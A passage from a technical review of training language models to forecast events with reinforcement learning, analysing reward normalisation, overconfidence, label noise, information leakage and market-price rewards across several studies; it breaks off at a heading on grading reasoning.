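In the artificial task, the model trained with standard GRPO gave 99% to every category with a true probability above 50% and 1% to every category below it, as the derivation predicts. Those forecasts should produce a calibration error of about 0.24 (own arithmetic), which is what Bereket and Leskovec measured. In the gene task, a model that gave only 1% and 99% forecasts and was right 67% of the time would have an error of 0.32. The GRPO-trained model's error was close to that, at 0.292.

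The overconfidence barely affected accuracy, because division pushes forecasts away from 50% without moving them across it. Accuracy was 75% for all four methods in the artificial task and 67% or 68% in the gene task. Ranking got worse because the model no longer distinguished an event with a 60% chance from one with a 95% chance.

Bereket and Leskovec also ruled out *clipping* as the cause of the overconfidence in their artificial task. Many developers update the model several times on one batch of rollouts and use clipping to limit how far the batch can change it, but clipping introduces its own bias. Neither ten updates per batch nor very tight clipping made much difference to calibration.

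The gene results probably overstate the harm a careful developer would see. For the other three methods, Bereket and Leskovec chose the checkpoint with the best reward on separate validation questions. They took GRPO's checkpoint from the same point in training, although its validation reward had begun to fall early, because they wanted to see where the model would end up. A developer who watched that reward would have stopped training sooner and kept a less overconfident model.

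### Replications and fixes

Turtel and colleagues had already compared standard GRPO with a version that omits the division, and the standard version showed the same drift towards 0% and 100% on Polymarket questions. *AlphaBet* later repeated the comparison, first with the Brier score as the reward and then with the log score, on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searched for its own evidence. Under both rewards, the division made the Brier and log scores worsen as training went on, while accuracy did not change significantly. Most of the damage was to calibration, and the forecasts had become too extreme.

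Division explains less about the models that Levy trained on resolved questions, which settled on 50% every time. On average, division pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100% without stopping at 50%, so something else probably made the models settle there.

The simplest fix is to leave the division out. Updates then vary more in size, which can make training less stable. Turtel and colleagues point out that this matters less with the Brier score, because no single reward can be worse than −1. A developer who still wants to rescale could divide by the standard deviation of the forecasts instead of the rewards. That standard deviation is the same whether the outcome is yes or no, so the forecast closest to the hidden probability would keep the highest expected advantage in every group.

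Another possible fix is to correct the forecasts after training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends comparing training on proper scores with learned corrections of this kind, which can outperform training a model specifically to forecast. In the artificial task, the correction could replace every 99% with 75% and every 1% with 25%, the average frequencies of yes in the two groups. The expected Brier score would improve from 0.245 to 0.188, but forecasting each question's true probability would score 0.167 (own arithmetic). The correction restores calibration but cannot recover the differences between questions that training erased.

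Skipping some groups of rollouts can also introduce a bias. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks that a rollout either passes or fails. If every rollout in a group passes, or every one fails, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Among the remaining groups, the mean reward overstates the model's success rate on hard problems and understates it on easy ones. This bias disappears when the mean reward is averaged over all groups. The paper extends the argument to continuous rewards when the trainer updates only on groups whose rewards differ by more than some threshold.

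In forecasting, such a filter would discard one outcome more often than the other. Suppose a group's forecasts run from 88% to 92%. The best and worst Brier rewards differ by 0.008 after a yes and by 0.072 after a no (own arithmetic). A trainer who skips groups with a difference below 0.02 would discard every yes and learn only from the noes, which push a correct 90% forecast down. So the same noise that causes overconfidence under division causes underconfidence under this filter.

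### Learning the same outcome twice

On the first pass through the training questions, a question's outcome has not influenced the model before it forecasts that question, unless a related question has already revealed the outcome. By the second pass, the model has already moved towards the recorded answer, and the next update moves it further.

Suppose the evidence supports 60%, the model starts at 60%, and each training pass closes a tenth of the gap between its forecast on that question and the resolution. After one pass, it gives 64% if the answer was yes and 54% if it was no. After 16 passes, it gives 93% or 11%. Its expected Brier score on these questions is then 0.008, although the best expected score from the evidence alone is 0.24 (own arithmetic). The model has learned what happened rather than how likely it was. This knowledge is useless on new questions, and the model may also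 have learned that extreme forecasts score better.

This kind of overfitting depends on noise. If the developer could reward forecasts against the hidden probability, a model that memorised the training set would be memorising correct forecasts. When the rewards come from real resolutions, the harm depends on how easily the model can tell the questions apart. In Bereket and Leskovec's artificial task, about 500 questions in each category share one forecast, so even with endless repetition the model could learn only the observed frequencies, which are typically within 2 percentage points of the true probabilities (own arithmetic). A language model, however, reads the full text of each question and can learn a separate answer for each.

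Even so, repeated passes are not always harmful. In the gene task, Qwen3-4B trained on the same questions up to 16 times, and the three methods without division still left it well calibrated on unseen genes. But Turtel and colleagues found that repetition led to severe overfitting on news questions. The difference may lie in the questions or the training settings. Bereket and Leskovec also used validation questions to choose when to stop training, which any developer can do.

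A model can also learn an outcome from another question. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on who won an election and then has to forecast who will win the primaries. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but they object that it teaches the model to forecast only a short way ahead. By the time the model reaches a question about June, it has already trained on outcomes from May, so it gets little practice at forecasting June from the previous autumn.

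### Rewards for winning, passing a mark or avoiding disaster

A developer might reward only the best-scoring forecast in each group. With the four rollouts in the table, the 80% forecast wins if the outcome is yes, and the 50% forecast wins if it is no. The correct forecast of 60% never wins, so training makes it rarer. Contestants competing for a single prize face the same incentive, but a model can respond to it without understanding the contest, because the updates reinforce whichever forecasts win.

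Rewarding every forecast that beats the market price would also cause exaggeration. Suppose the market gives 60% and the evidence supports 65%. Any forecast above 60% beats the market if the outcome is yes and loses to it if the outcome is no, so 66% and 100% earn the same expected reward. Rewarding Brier scores below a fixed threshold causes the same problem as the employer's bonus for scores below 0.05. Under that bonus, a model does best by confidently forecasting yes or no even when the chance is 50% (own arithmetic).

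These rewards start from a proper score and then discard how much better or worse a forecast did. If the developer had compared the forecasts with the hidden probability instead of the outcome, the same rules would have favoured forecasts close to that probability. Here too, the harm requires both an uncertain outcome and a rule that handles it badly.

Limiting the log score to keep it finite can slightly change the best forecast. *AlphaBet* treated any probability below 0.1% for the actual outcome as 0.1%, which caps the loss at 6.91. The model then loses no more by giving that outcome 0% than by giving it 0.1%. *AlphaBet* proves that the limited score is no longer proper. For events with a probability below about 0.27%, a forecast of 0% gets a better expected score than the true probability (own arithmetic). The Brier score needs no such limit.

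### Wrong answers in the training record

Resolution errors distort training even if the developer processes the reward correctly. As explained earlier, flipping a share η of the recorded answers moves the best forecast from p to p + η(1 − 2p), so a model trained on those answers learns to be slightly underconfident.

Under the log score the cost of ignoring such errors comes mostly from near-certain events. In the case that Paleka and colleagues work out, with hidden probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster who reports each one exactly has an expected log score of ½ + η. If the forecaster instead keeps every forecast between t and 1 − t, the expected score is

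½ + η − t(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − t).

This is lowest at t = 2η/(1 + 2η), where it improves on the exact forecasts by 2η − ln(1 + 2η). The table gives the limits for three error rates, which I calculated from their formulas.

| Wrong answers | Best limits | Exact forecasts | Limited forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% and 98.0% | 0.510 | 0.5098 |
| 3% | 5.7% and 94.3% | 0.530 | 0.5283 |
| 5% | 9.1% and 90.9% | 0.550 | 0.5453 |

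The average gain is small because few questions in this set are near-certain. On a question with a hidden probability of 99.9% and a 3% error rate, limiting the forecast to 94.3% improves the expected log score from 0.215 to 0.145. Limiting is also cruder than shifting every forecast to p + η(1 − 2p), which would improve the average in the 3% row to 0.5271, a gain about two thirds larger. Under the Brier score, ignoring a 3% error rate worsens the expected score by at most 0.0009 on any question (own arithmetic).

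Paleka and colleagues assume that the record is equally likely to show a yes as a no and a no as a yes. A lookup program that records a no whenever it finds no report of the event would mostly make the first error. If it misses 3% of yeses, the best forecast for a 99% event falls to 96%, while the best forecast for a 1% event stays at about 1% (own arithmetic). A model trained on that record would become too cautious only about likely events.

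Underconfidence from wrong answers would not offset the overconfidence from group normalisation. With 3% of answers flipped, an event with a hidden probability of 99% is still recorded as a yes 96% of the time. The expected slope of the divided update falls from 0.98/s to 0.92/s, so the update still pushes the forecast towards 100% (own arithmetic).

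## What models trained on resolved outcomes have achieved

Several groups have improved language models' forecasts by training the models on resolved questions, so outcome noise doesn't prevent learning. The size of the improvement is less certain, because many of the test sets contain only a few hundred questions and a gain of 0.02 in the average Brier score is small compared with the effect of luck on any single forecast's score.

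### An early result on Polymarket

Turtel and colleagues tested their 14-billion-parameter model on 1,265 Polymarket questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. They compared four training methods. Two were versions of GRPO, one that divides by the spread of rewards and one that doesn't. The third, *ReMax*, subtracts a learned baseline from each reward without dividing. The fourth learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They trained first on 10,000 Polymarket questions and later on a set that added about 100,000 automatically generated ones. The GRPO and ReMax runs went through the questions once, in date order.

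The table shows the main results. Both trained models in it used the larger set, and a missing or unreadable forecast counts as 50%.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Brier difference from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.215 | 0.089 | |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 | −0.025 |
| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 | −0.023 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 | −0.013 |
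| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 | −0.064 |

The 95% interval for the ReMax score runs from 0.178 to 0.203. This interval is as wide as the gain over the base model, but much of that uncertainty comes from luck that affected both models equally. In a paired test, the gain has a p-value below 0.001. The lead of 0.011 over o1, which is probably a far larger model, has a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05. The other trained model's lead of 0.010 over o1 is not significant.

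These tests treat the questions as independent. The gain over the base model would stay significant even if the 1,265 questions carried only as much information as 450 independent ones, but the lead over o1 would lose its significance at about 730, or possibly at a higher number (own arithmetic). One question is whether Donald Trump will say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, and a few groups of questions that each concern a single event could reduce the effective number to 730. Turtel and colleagues also compared their four methods on the same questions that they used for the final result. If the methods were equally good, the best score would look about 0.002 too good by chance (own arithmetic). That is small compared with the gain over the base model but a noticeable part of the lead over o1.

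Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the base model and the Polymarket price. Part of the remaining gap is probably due to the model being given only news headlines, while traders could use any information.

Turtel and colleagues also simulated buying one share on every question, at the last quoted price plus one cent. The ReMax model earned $52 on a total stake of $433, and o1 earned $39. If the prices had been right, 1,265 such bets would have lost about $13 on average, with a standard deviation of about $14. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the $52. It could easily explain the $13 lead over o1, which would have a standard error of about $14 if the two models took opposite sides on a quarter of the questions (own arithmetic).

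Almost all of the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%. On these questions, the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied (interval 8.0 to 15.7). The width of that interval suggests that about half of the test questions were in this price range (own arithmetic). Some of those prices may have been near 50% because few people had traded yet, in which case a real buyer might not have got the quoted price.

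### Comparisons that change several things at once

The clearest comparison in the study is between GRPO with and without the division, because nothing else differed. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. These shares don't depend on how the test questions resolved, so luck in the test outcomes can't explain the difference. For the question about the word "Ukraine", the model trained with division generated reasoning that put the chance at "almost zero" and then gave an answer of exactly 0. Some answers from the model trained without division switched to Chinese mid-sentence or became gibberish.

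For the larger training set, Turtel and colleagues added guard-rails that lowered the reward for gibberish, text in the wrong language and missing explanations. In a run with both changes, 13.1% of forecasts fell in the two extreme ranges, up from 7.9%. The rise could come from the extra questions or from the guard-rails. Extreme forecasts were surely appropriate for some of the questions, so the rise isn't necessarily a bad sign.

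The effect of the extra 100,000 training questions is also unclear. After training on 10,000 questions, ReMax scored 0.199, with an interval of 0.187 to 0.211. Its later score of 0.190 reflects both the extra questions and the combining of seven forecasts. If the model's repeated answers to one question typically vary by 10 percentage points around their mean, averaging seven of them improves the expected score by 0.0086 (own arithmetic), which is nearly all of the 0.009 difference between the two scores. The score of 0.192 for GRPO without division is better evidence that training worked, because Turtel and colleagues don't describe it as a combination of several forecasts.

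### Later systems

The next table compares this study with three later ones. *AlphaBet* sums the squared error over all possible answers, so its Brier scores run from 0 to 2.

| Study | Training questions | Test questions | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 10,000, then about 110,000 | 1,265 | Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190 |
| Han and colleagues | About 2,600 over eight days | 500, all on one day | Better Brier score, accuracy and calibration in three models |
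| *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* | 52,183 from news, 2,000 from Metaculus | 302 and 86, from May to August 2025 | An 8-billion-parameter model competitive with much larger ones |
| *AlphaBet* | 1,028 events | 230 events and 343 questions, from March to May 2026 | Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, and from 0.612 to 0.528 |

The scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the questions differ in difficulty. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* avoids rankings across papers, citing an audit of 12 benchmark papers that found substantial gaps in what they disclosed, including missing descriptions of the software around the model.

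Han and colleagues trained three models, with three to eight billion parameters each, on live questions for eight days. On average, 36% of the 500 daily questions had no available answer at the scheduled time, which left about 2,600 for training over the eight days (own arithmetic). The researchers then tested all nine daily versions of each model, including the untrained one, on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy generally rose over the days, and the Brier score and calibration error improved.

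If the first and last versions' forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, the difference between their Brier scores on 500 independent questions has a standard error of at most 0.0045. But questions from one day share that day's weather, markets and news. An average correlation of only 0.01 between score differences would make 500 questions about as informative as 83 independent ones and raise the standard error to 0.011 (own arithmetic). Han and colleagues draw a bootstrap interval around each daily score and do not mention grouping related questions. These intervals also include luck that all nine versions share, so they are a poor guide to the uncertainty in the change from one day to another. All three models improved, which is some reassurance, although they shared the same training outcomes and the same test outcomes.

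Han and colleagues also report that Jeen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 resolved yes/no questions. The training notably improved the model's results on a Metaculus benchmark.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* tries to make the reward less noisy by using questions with many possible answers, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine. A model is less likely to guess the right answer to these by luck than to a yes/no question. The developers used language models to write such questions from about 248,000 news articles, then discarded most of the questions. The trained model, OpenForecaster, gives one answer and the probability that it is right.

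The reward combines a Brier score for that probability with a bonus for a correct answer. An honest guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward 0.0025 higher than giving up under the Brier part alone, and 0.0525 higher with the bonus (own arithmetic). The bonus doesn't depend on the stated probability, so honest probabilities remain optimal. A model trained without the bonus answered "Unknown" on about 40% of the validation questions, compared with about 4% for one trained with it.

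OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, on 302 test questions from news outlets that the training data did not include. It also had the best accuracy on 86 questions from FutureX, a live forecasting benchmark. The standard error of an accuracy is at most 2.9 percentage points on 302 questions and 5.4 on 86 (own arithmetic), so only large differences on FutureX are informative. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained 25 percentage points of accuracy on the 302 questions, far more than sampling error would explain. Some of that gain could come from the trained model guessing on questions where the untrained model gave no answer.

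*AlphaBet* handles dependence between forecasts more carefully than the other studies. Its main test uses 230 events from *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment that replays past news day by day. The agents forecast each event on several dates, which makes 797 forecasting tasks. The bootstrap resamples whole events to keep these related forecasts together. The interval for the Brier score was 0.685 to 0.777 for the base model and 0.574 to 0.677 for the trained model. Even if the two scores are treated as independent, the improvement of 0.105 is about three standard errors (own arithmetic). Different events can still share a cause, and this bootstrap does not account for that.

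Training also reduced the gap between the model's log score and the prediction market's. The model scored 0.73 worse than the market before training and 0.40 worse afterwards, so a little less than half of the gap closed, similar to the two fifths in Turtel and colleagues' study. The trained model's Brier score was 0.626 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 0.624, but with intervals of about ±0.05, the difference is too small to tell which is better.

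*AlphaBet* also used the OpenForecaster method to train its own base model on 52,183 newly generated questions. The trained model scored 0.765 on the main test, worse than the untrained model's 0.731, although it did better on FutureX. More training questions therefore don't guarantee a better forecaster. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenForecaster, which was trained with a fixed set of articles but had to search for its own in the test. It also gives a probability for only one answer, and the test spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options.

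Not every attempt has worked well. Levy found that training on resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus was less effective than training on Polymarket prices. Other weak results may have gone unpublished, so the published gains are probably larger than a typical attempt would achieve.

### What the gains consist of

A better Brier score can come from better calibration, better discrimination between events, or fewer invalid answers. *AlphaBet* makes it possible to estimate some of these contributions. It saved the articles that the base model and the trained model had found, then gave them to several models that could read but not search. The table shows the resulting Brier scores.

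| Reader | Base model's articles | Trained model's articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Trained model | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |

Every model tested did better with the articles the trained model found, by 0.011 to 0.016, and each gain is significant at the 5% level. Training therefore improved the searches in a way that also helps other models. But the trained model beat the base model by about 0.06 when both read the same articles, so roughly four fifths of the total gain of 0.074 came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities (this report's calculation).

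The scores without articles suggest that much of the trained model's improvement was in calibration. Assigning equal probabilities to all options scores 0.771 on these questions. The base model did worse than that, so its guesses without evidence were too confident, while the trained model did only slightly better, at 0.765. With articles, the trained model's advantage over the base model grew from about 0.035 to 0.06, which suggests that it also learned to use evidence better.

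In the main test, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. Better calibration alone can't explain this, because making a forecast less extreme doesn't change which option it gives the highest probability.

Another part of the gain may come from producing fewer unusable forecasts. The gain was 0.105 in the main test but 0.074 when the models read saved articles. The main test gives an unusable forecast the worst possible score of 2, while the reading test replaces it with equal probabilities. If 2% of the base model's forecasts in the main test were unusable, this scoring rule would account for about 0.025 of the difference between the two gains (own arithmetic). That rate is plausible, since nearly 4% of forecasts were unusable in one of *AlphaBet*'s runs with group normalisation. However, fewer unusable forecasts can't explain the whole gain, because FutureX leaves them out of the Brier score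 and the gain there was still 0.084.

Better calibration seems to explain less of the gain for Turtel and colleagues' model. The calibration score is a mean of squared gaps, so it can't be smaller than the square of the average gap, which is 0.008 for the base model and 0.004 for the ReMax model. If the gaps are similar in all ten bins, better calibration accounts for only about 0.004 of the 0.025 gain. Larger gaps in a few bins would raise that share, but to explain the whole gain, the base model's root-mean-square gap would have to be at least 17 percentage points when its average gap is only 9 (own arithmetic). Some of the improvement must therefore be in discrimination, including whatever the model gained by combining seven forecasts.

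The calibration gain is also less certain than the Brier gain. With 1,265 questions in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show a calibration error of about 0.03 by chance. The ReMax model's calibration error is 0.062, with an interval of 0.041 to 0.082. If the base model's interval is about as wide and the two estimates are independent, the difference between the models is 1.8 standard errors (own arithmetic).

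Calibration should be the easier part of forecasting skill to learn from noisy outcomes. With hidden probabilities near 50%, *AlphaBet*'s 1,028 training events are enough to detect an error of about 3 percentage points shared by all forecasts, but separate errors on 20 equally common kinds of event would each have to be about 14 points to be detected (own arithmetic). In line with this, OpenForecaster's calibration also improved on general knowledge and science questions unrelated to forecasting.

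Discrimination can also improve through general habits, such as opening the full article instead of trusting a search summary. This may explain why 1,028 events were enough to improve *AlphaBet*'s searches. Han and colleagues found gains in most subject areas after only eight days, which is more consistent with general habits than with new knowledge of each subject.

Training *AlphaBet* on several dates per event instead of one improved its score from 0.668 to 0.626. The improvement was largest for early forecasts, at 0.072 for those made more than 14 days ahead compared with 0.017 for those made within three days.

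### Short periods and single runs

All of these test sets cover short periods, from one day to about four months. A model can do well in such a period by learning an average forecast that happens to suit it. For example, 29% of the questions in Bosse and colleagues' test resolved yes, and lowering every forecast until the average matched that rate would improve the Brier score by about 0.011 (own arithmetic). The improvement would last as long as yeses remained that rare, but it would disappear on a set of questions with more of them.

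Gains can also be specific to a type of question. OpenForecaster's developers found that training only on open questions did not improve forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus, so they added yes/no questions to the training set. Models that Han and colleagues trained on yes/no questions did improve on a benchmark that also included multiple-choice and numerical questions, though that test ran for five days with at most 50 questions a day.

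The intervals also don't account for luck in the training outcomes. *AlphaBet* states that its intervals cover variation across test questions for the reported checkpoints. Different training outcomes might have produced a better or worse model, and a larger test set would not reveal this. Levy's two runs with different coin flips suggest that the effect can be large. *AlphaBet*'s three versions all beat the base model on the main test, but they were trained on the same 1,028 outcomes.

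### Information from after the forecast date

Tests on past events can overstate skill if the model has access to later information. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* distinguishes evidence dated after the forecast from outcomes already in the model's original training data. Comparing a model before and after training cancels some of this advantage, because both versions have it, but not if training teaches the model to look for leaked answers. The advantage can also distort any comparison with the market.

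Turtel and colleagues used another model, o3, to find and remove test questions whose headlines contained later information. They also kept only test questions whose original closing date had passed, because a question about whether something will happen by the end of next year can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Without this filter, a set of recently resolved questions would contain too many yeses among those with distant deadlines.

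OpenForecaster uses only articles published at least a month before a question resolves, which is safer but excludes evidence a real forecaster would have. *AlphaBet* uses stored copies of articles dated no later than the forecast. This still allows articles published later on the day of the forecast, although the benchmark excludes cases where the evidence reveals the outcome.

Training questions can also leak their answers. More than 40% of the generated questions that OpenForecaster's developers had selected contained the answer in their own text. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for the answer in the question. A model trained on 10,000 fully filtered questions did better than one trained on 30,000 questions with only the leaks removed.

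Han and colleagues avoid leaked outcomes because nobody knows the answers when their models forecast. But their models can search prediction markets and betting sites, so the models may have partly learned to find a price and repeat it. This would improve their Brier scores without making them better at judging evidence. Repeating the test with those sites blocked would be one way to check.

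## Less noisy rewards and the errors they bring

A developer who finds outcomes too noisy can use a less noisy reward, such as how closely a forecast matches a market price or how highly a grader rates the model's reasoning. But these rewards have errors of their own, some of which don't average out.

### How many outcomes one price is worth

Suppose n independent questions all have the same hidden probability p. The share that resolve yes is an estimate of p, with an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n. Suppose also that a prediction market's price is too high by b on every one of these questions. The squared error of the price is b², however many questions there are. The two errors are equal when

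n = p(1 − p)/b².

If p is 40% and the price is 45%, the break-even number of questions, n, is 0.24/0.0025 = 96 (own arithmetic). The average outcome is a better guide to p than the price only when there are more than 96 such questions. On a single question, the price is off by 5 percentage points, while the outcome is typically off by 49. The break-even number depends heavily on the size of the price's error.

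| Error in the price | Questions before outcomes are the better guide |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 2,400 |
| 2 points | 600 |
| 5 points | 96 |
| 10 points | 24 |

Statisticians describe this as a choice between variance and bias. Outcomes have a large variance but no bias if the record is accurate, whereas the price in this example has a bias and no variance. Real prices have both. A price may be 5 points too high on one question and 5 points too low on the next. These errors average out much as outcome noise does, but faster, so b should include only the error that all the questions share.

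Someone who knew b could average the price and the share of yeses to get a smaller error. At 96 questions, an equal average has half the squared error of either alone. With one question, the best average puts about 1% of the weight on the outcome (own arithmetic). In practice nobody knows b, and estimating it requires outcomes.

### A price at forecast time and a later one

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* adds a third candidate, a price from some time between the forecast and the resolution. In its example, someone asks in December whether SpaceX will launch a spacecraft and return it from orbit by June. Initial tests in February succeed with probability π. The mission then succeeds with probability β if the tests went well and α if they did not, so the hidden probability in December is

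p = (1 − π)α + πβ.

The paper calls this a hypothetical event Bayesian network, a diagram of which events change the probabilities of which others. The market price is different in December than in February, once the test results are known.

Suppose π is 0.4, α is 0.2 and β is 0.7, which makes p 40%. If traders wrongly think the tests have an even chance of success but are right about everything else, the December price is 45%. The February price is either 20% or 70%, and it averages 40% over many similar missions, which removes the error. Its variance is 0.06, compared with 0.24 for outcomes. The average February price is a more accurate estimate of p than the December price after 24 similar missions, and more accurate than the average outcome for any number of missions.

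The February price helps much less if traders judge the tests correctly but overrate the mission by 5 points whatever the tests show. It then has the same bias as the December price, plus some noise, so it is never the best guide. Traders may well make both mistakes. If they give the tests an even chance and also overrate the mission by 2 points, the December price is the best guide for up to 13 similar missions, the February price is best for 14 to about 450, and outcomes are best for more than that (own arithmetic).

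The paper simulated this network under three assumptions about traders' errors. Each simulation drew N similar events and measured how far the average December price, the average February price and the average outcome were from p. The average December price was closest when N was small, and the average outcome was closest when N was large. When traders' shared errors were larger, the average outcome became the closest at a smaller N. The average February price was closest at moderate N when traders were especially unsure about the tests.

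The paper concludes from this that developers should reward models with prices on rare kinds of question and with outcomes on common ones. That follows from the arithmetic, but the simulation can't show where the boundary between rare and common lies for real markets, because it used assumed values for the traders' errors rather than measured ones. It is also unclear how to count similar questions for a language model, which may apply what it learns from one kind of question to another.

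### Training on market prices

Levy's models settled on 50% when they trained on resolved questions, but he got much better results by training on market prices. He took the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading and used each current price as the right answer. Another language model searched the web and wrote a short news summary for each question. The reward was the negative of the forecast's expected log score, calculated as if the price were the hidden probability. The table gives that expected log score, where lower is better.

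| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.661 | 0.415 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.975 | 0.305 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.995 | 0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | 0.62 | |

The trained models beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model with more recent knowledge. But before training, all three scored worse than a forecaster who always says 50%, which gives 0.693 on this measure whatever the prices are. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning roughly how high prices tend to be. If the prices averaged 15%, a model that always answered 15% would score about 0.42, close to the scores of two of the three trained models (own arithmetic).

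All three model sizes stopped improving with training at about the same level. Levy thinks this is because the summaries limited what any model could know. In one case, the market probability that the Israel–Iran ceasefire had broken by a past deadline was 0.6%. The summary incorrectly stated that it had, and the trained model's answer was 100%. Longer summaries helped Claude considerably more than they helped the small models, so lack of information was probably one limit.

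Two other factors could explain part of the plateau. First, even an exact copy of the prices has an expected log score above zero (for example, 0.28 if every price is 8% or 92%, own arithmetic), so the best model may have had little room to improve. Second, each size had only two runs, and the 7-billion-parameter model produced both the best and the worst of the six runs, so a moderate benefit from size could easily go unnoticed.

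Models learn quickly from price rewards because prices contain no outcome noise. If a model's forecasts are 5 points too high, the first price is enough to correct them in the right direction, while it takes outcomes from about 400 questions to detect the same error at two standard deviations when the true probabilities are 50%. Levy concludes that training on true probabilities would be orders of magnitude faster than training on sampled outcomes. His experiment with maths problems supports the direction of that claim, though he now thinks that dividing by the spread of rewards weakened the outcome-based runs.

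Prices can't show a model where the market is wrong. Levy's test also used prices, so a model that copied an error shared among traders would have scored better for it. *Advancing Event Forecasting* argues that a model trained only on prices will struggle to surpass the market. This is right about errors the model can predict, such as traders overrating every long shot, but a model can't learn to reproduce errors that vary at random. If prices scatter 5 points above and below p, they carry an average penalty of 0.0025, and a model that learned the average price for each kind of evidence would avoid it. This is an argument rather than a measured result, and traders usually know things that a short summary leaves out.

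Thin trading also adds error because a few people can set the price. Levy avoided this by using the busiest markets, but that restricted him to questions that many people wanted to bet on.

### Mixing prices with outcomes

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) describes an early attempt to use both. The researchers had GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 write 73,632 pieces of reasoning about resolved questions, each ending in a forecast. They kept those whose forecasts had a better Brier score than the forecasting platform's crowd. Because that selection could make the model overconfident, they also discarded forecasts more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and averaged the rest with it. This left 13,253 examples, and they trained a version of GPT-4 to imitate the 6,000 most recent.

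*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* describes the rule as a band that stretches 15 points from the market price towards the outcome. The filter has that effect because a forecast can beat the crowd only by being closer to the outcome. But the description omits the averaging, which kept every target within 7.5 points of the crowd.

The band limits overconfidence without removing its cause. Suppose the surviving forecasts are on average 7.5 points closer to the outcome than the crowd's forecast, and the same number survive whether the answer is yes or no. After averaging, the target is 3.75 points above the crowd's forecast if the answer was yes and 3.75 below if it was no. When the crowd correctly says 70%, the average target is 71.5%. When the crowd says 70% but the evidence supports 60%, the average target is 70.75%, so the model moves further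 from the right answer (own arithmetic). As with group normalisation, the direction of the change depends on whether the event is more likely than not, not on whether the current forecast is too high.

A simple weighted average avoids this. If the target is 90% price and 10% outcome, the average target in the last example is 69%, which removes only a tenth of the price's error. A developer can remove more of the error by putting more weight on outcomes, but this also adds noise.

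However, no weighting reveals the price's error sooner than outcomes alone would. Suppose the model has learned to forecast 45%, the market's price, and the evidence supports 40%. Giving outcomes a tenth of the weight makes both the correction and the noise a tenth as large, so it still takes about 380 questions for the correction to reach two standard deviations of the noise (own arithmetic). The price does give the model a better starting point, because the model gets within 5 points of p almost immediately and only has to learn the remaining correction from outcomes.

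*Advancing Event Forecasting* also suggests penalising forecasts that differ from the market price, with a smaller penalty where few people trade, or showing the model the price as evidence. If the model sees the price but is rewarded on outcomes, it can learn when to depart from the market, and in the long run the reward doesn't push it towards the market's errors. But it may learn little about forecasting questions that have no market.

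The GPT-4 system got an average Brier score of 0.179 on its test questions, against 0.149 for the crowd. Averaging its forecasts with the crowd's gave a score of 0.146. The system combined trained and untrained models, so these scores don't show how much the selection rule alone contributed.

### Later forecasts as labels

A later market price can also serve as the label for a question that has not resolved. *Advancing Event Forecasting* proposes using the model's own later forecast where no market exists. If a model forecasts the SpaceX mission in December and again in February, the February forecast uses the test results and can serve as the label for the December one.

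Training on its own later forecasts teaches the model to anticipate how its forecasts will change. If it overestimates the chance that the tests succeed, its February forecasts will on average be lower than its December ones, and training on them removes the error. But if the model assigns a 90% chance of success after successful tests when the evidence supports only 70%, its December forecast moves towards 48% instead of 40% (own arithmetic). Further training on its own forecasts won't reveal this error, because the forecasts can be consistent over time and still be wrong.

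Choosing which later forecasts to use can add a bias. The paper suggests that later prices are especially useful when they are close to 0% or 100% and far from the earlier price. If a question asks whether something will happen within a year, the price after three months is near 100% if the event has already happened, but may still be 8% if it has not. A developer who keeps only prices above 95% or below 5% would keep the questions where the event has happened and discard most of the rest.

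The paper also proposes using later forecasts as rewards on questions with no clear resolution, such as whether ChatGPT had a positive effect on English education. Because such questions have no agreed answer, this trains a model to predict a later opinion, and no set of outcomes can show whether that opinion was right.

Another of the paper's proposals is to base rewards on more outcomes rather than on opinions. A model that forecasts an election could also earn rewards for related questions, such as whether a candidate will lead the October polls. Those questions resolve sooner, but they share causes with the election, so they provide less evidence of skill than independent questions would. The paper suggests that developers might also write such questions in hindsight, about factors that turned out to matter. That seems risky, because the questions would then include surprising events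 more often than they occur in the world, and honest forecasts of those events would look too low.

### Grading the reasoning

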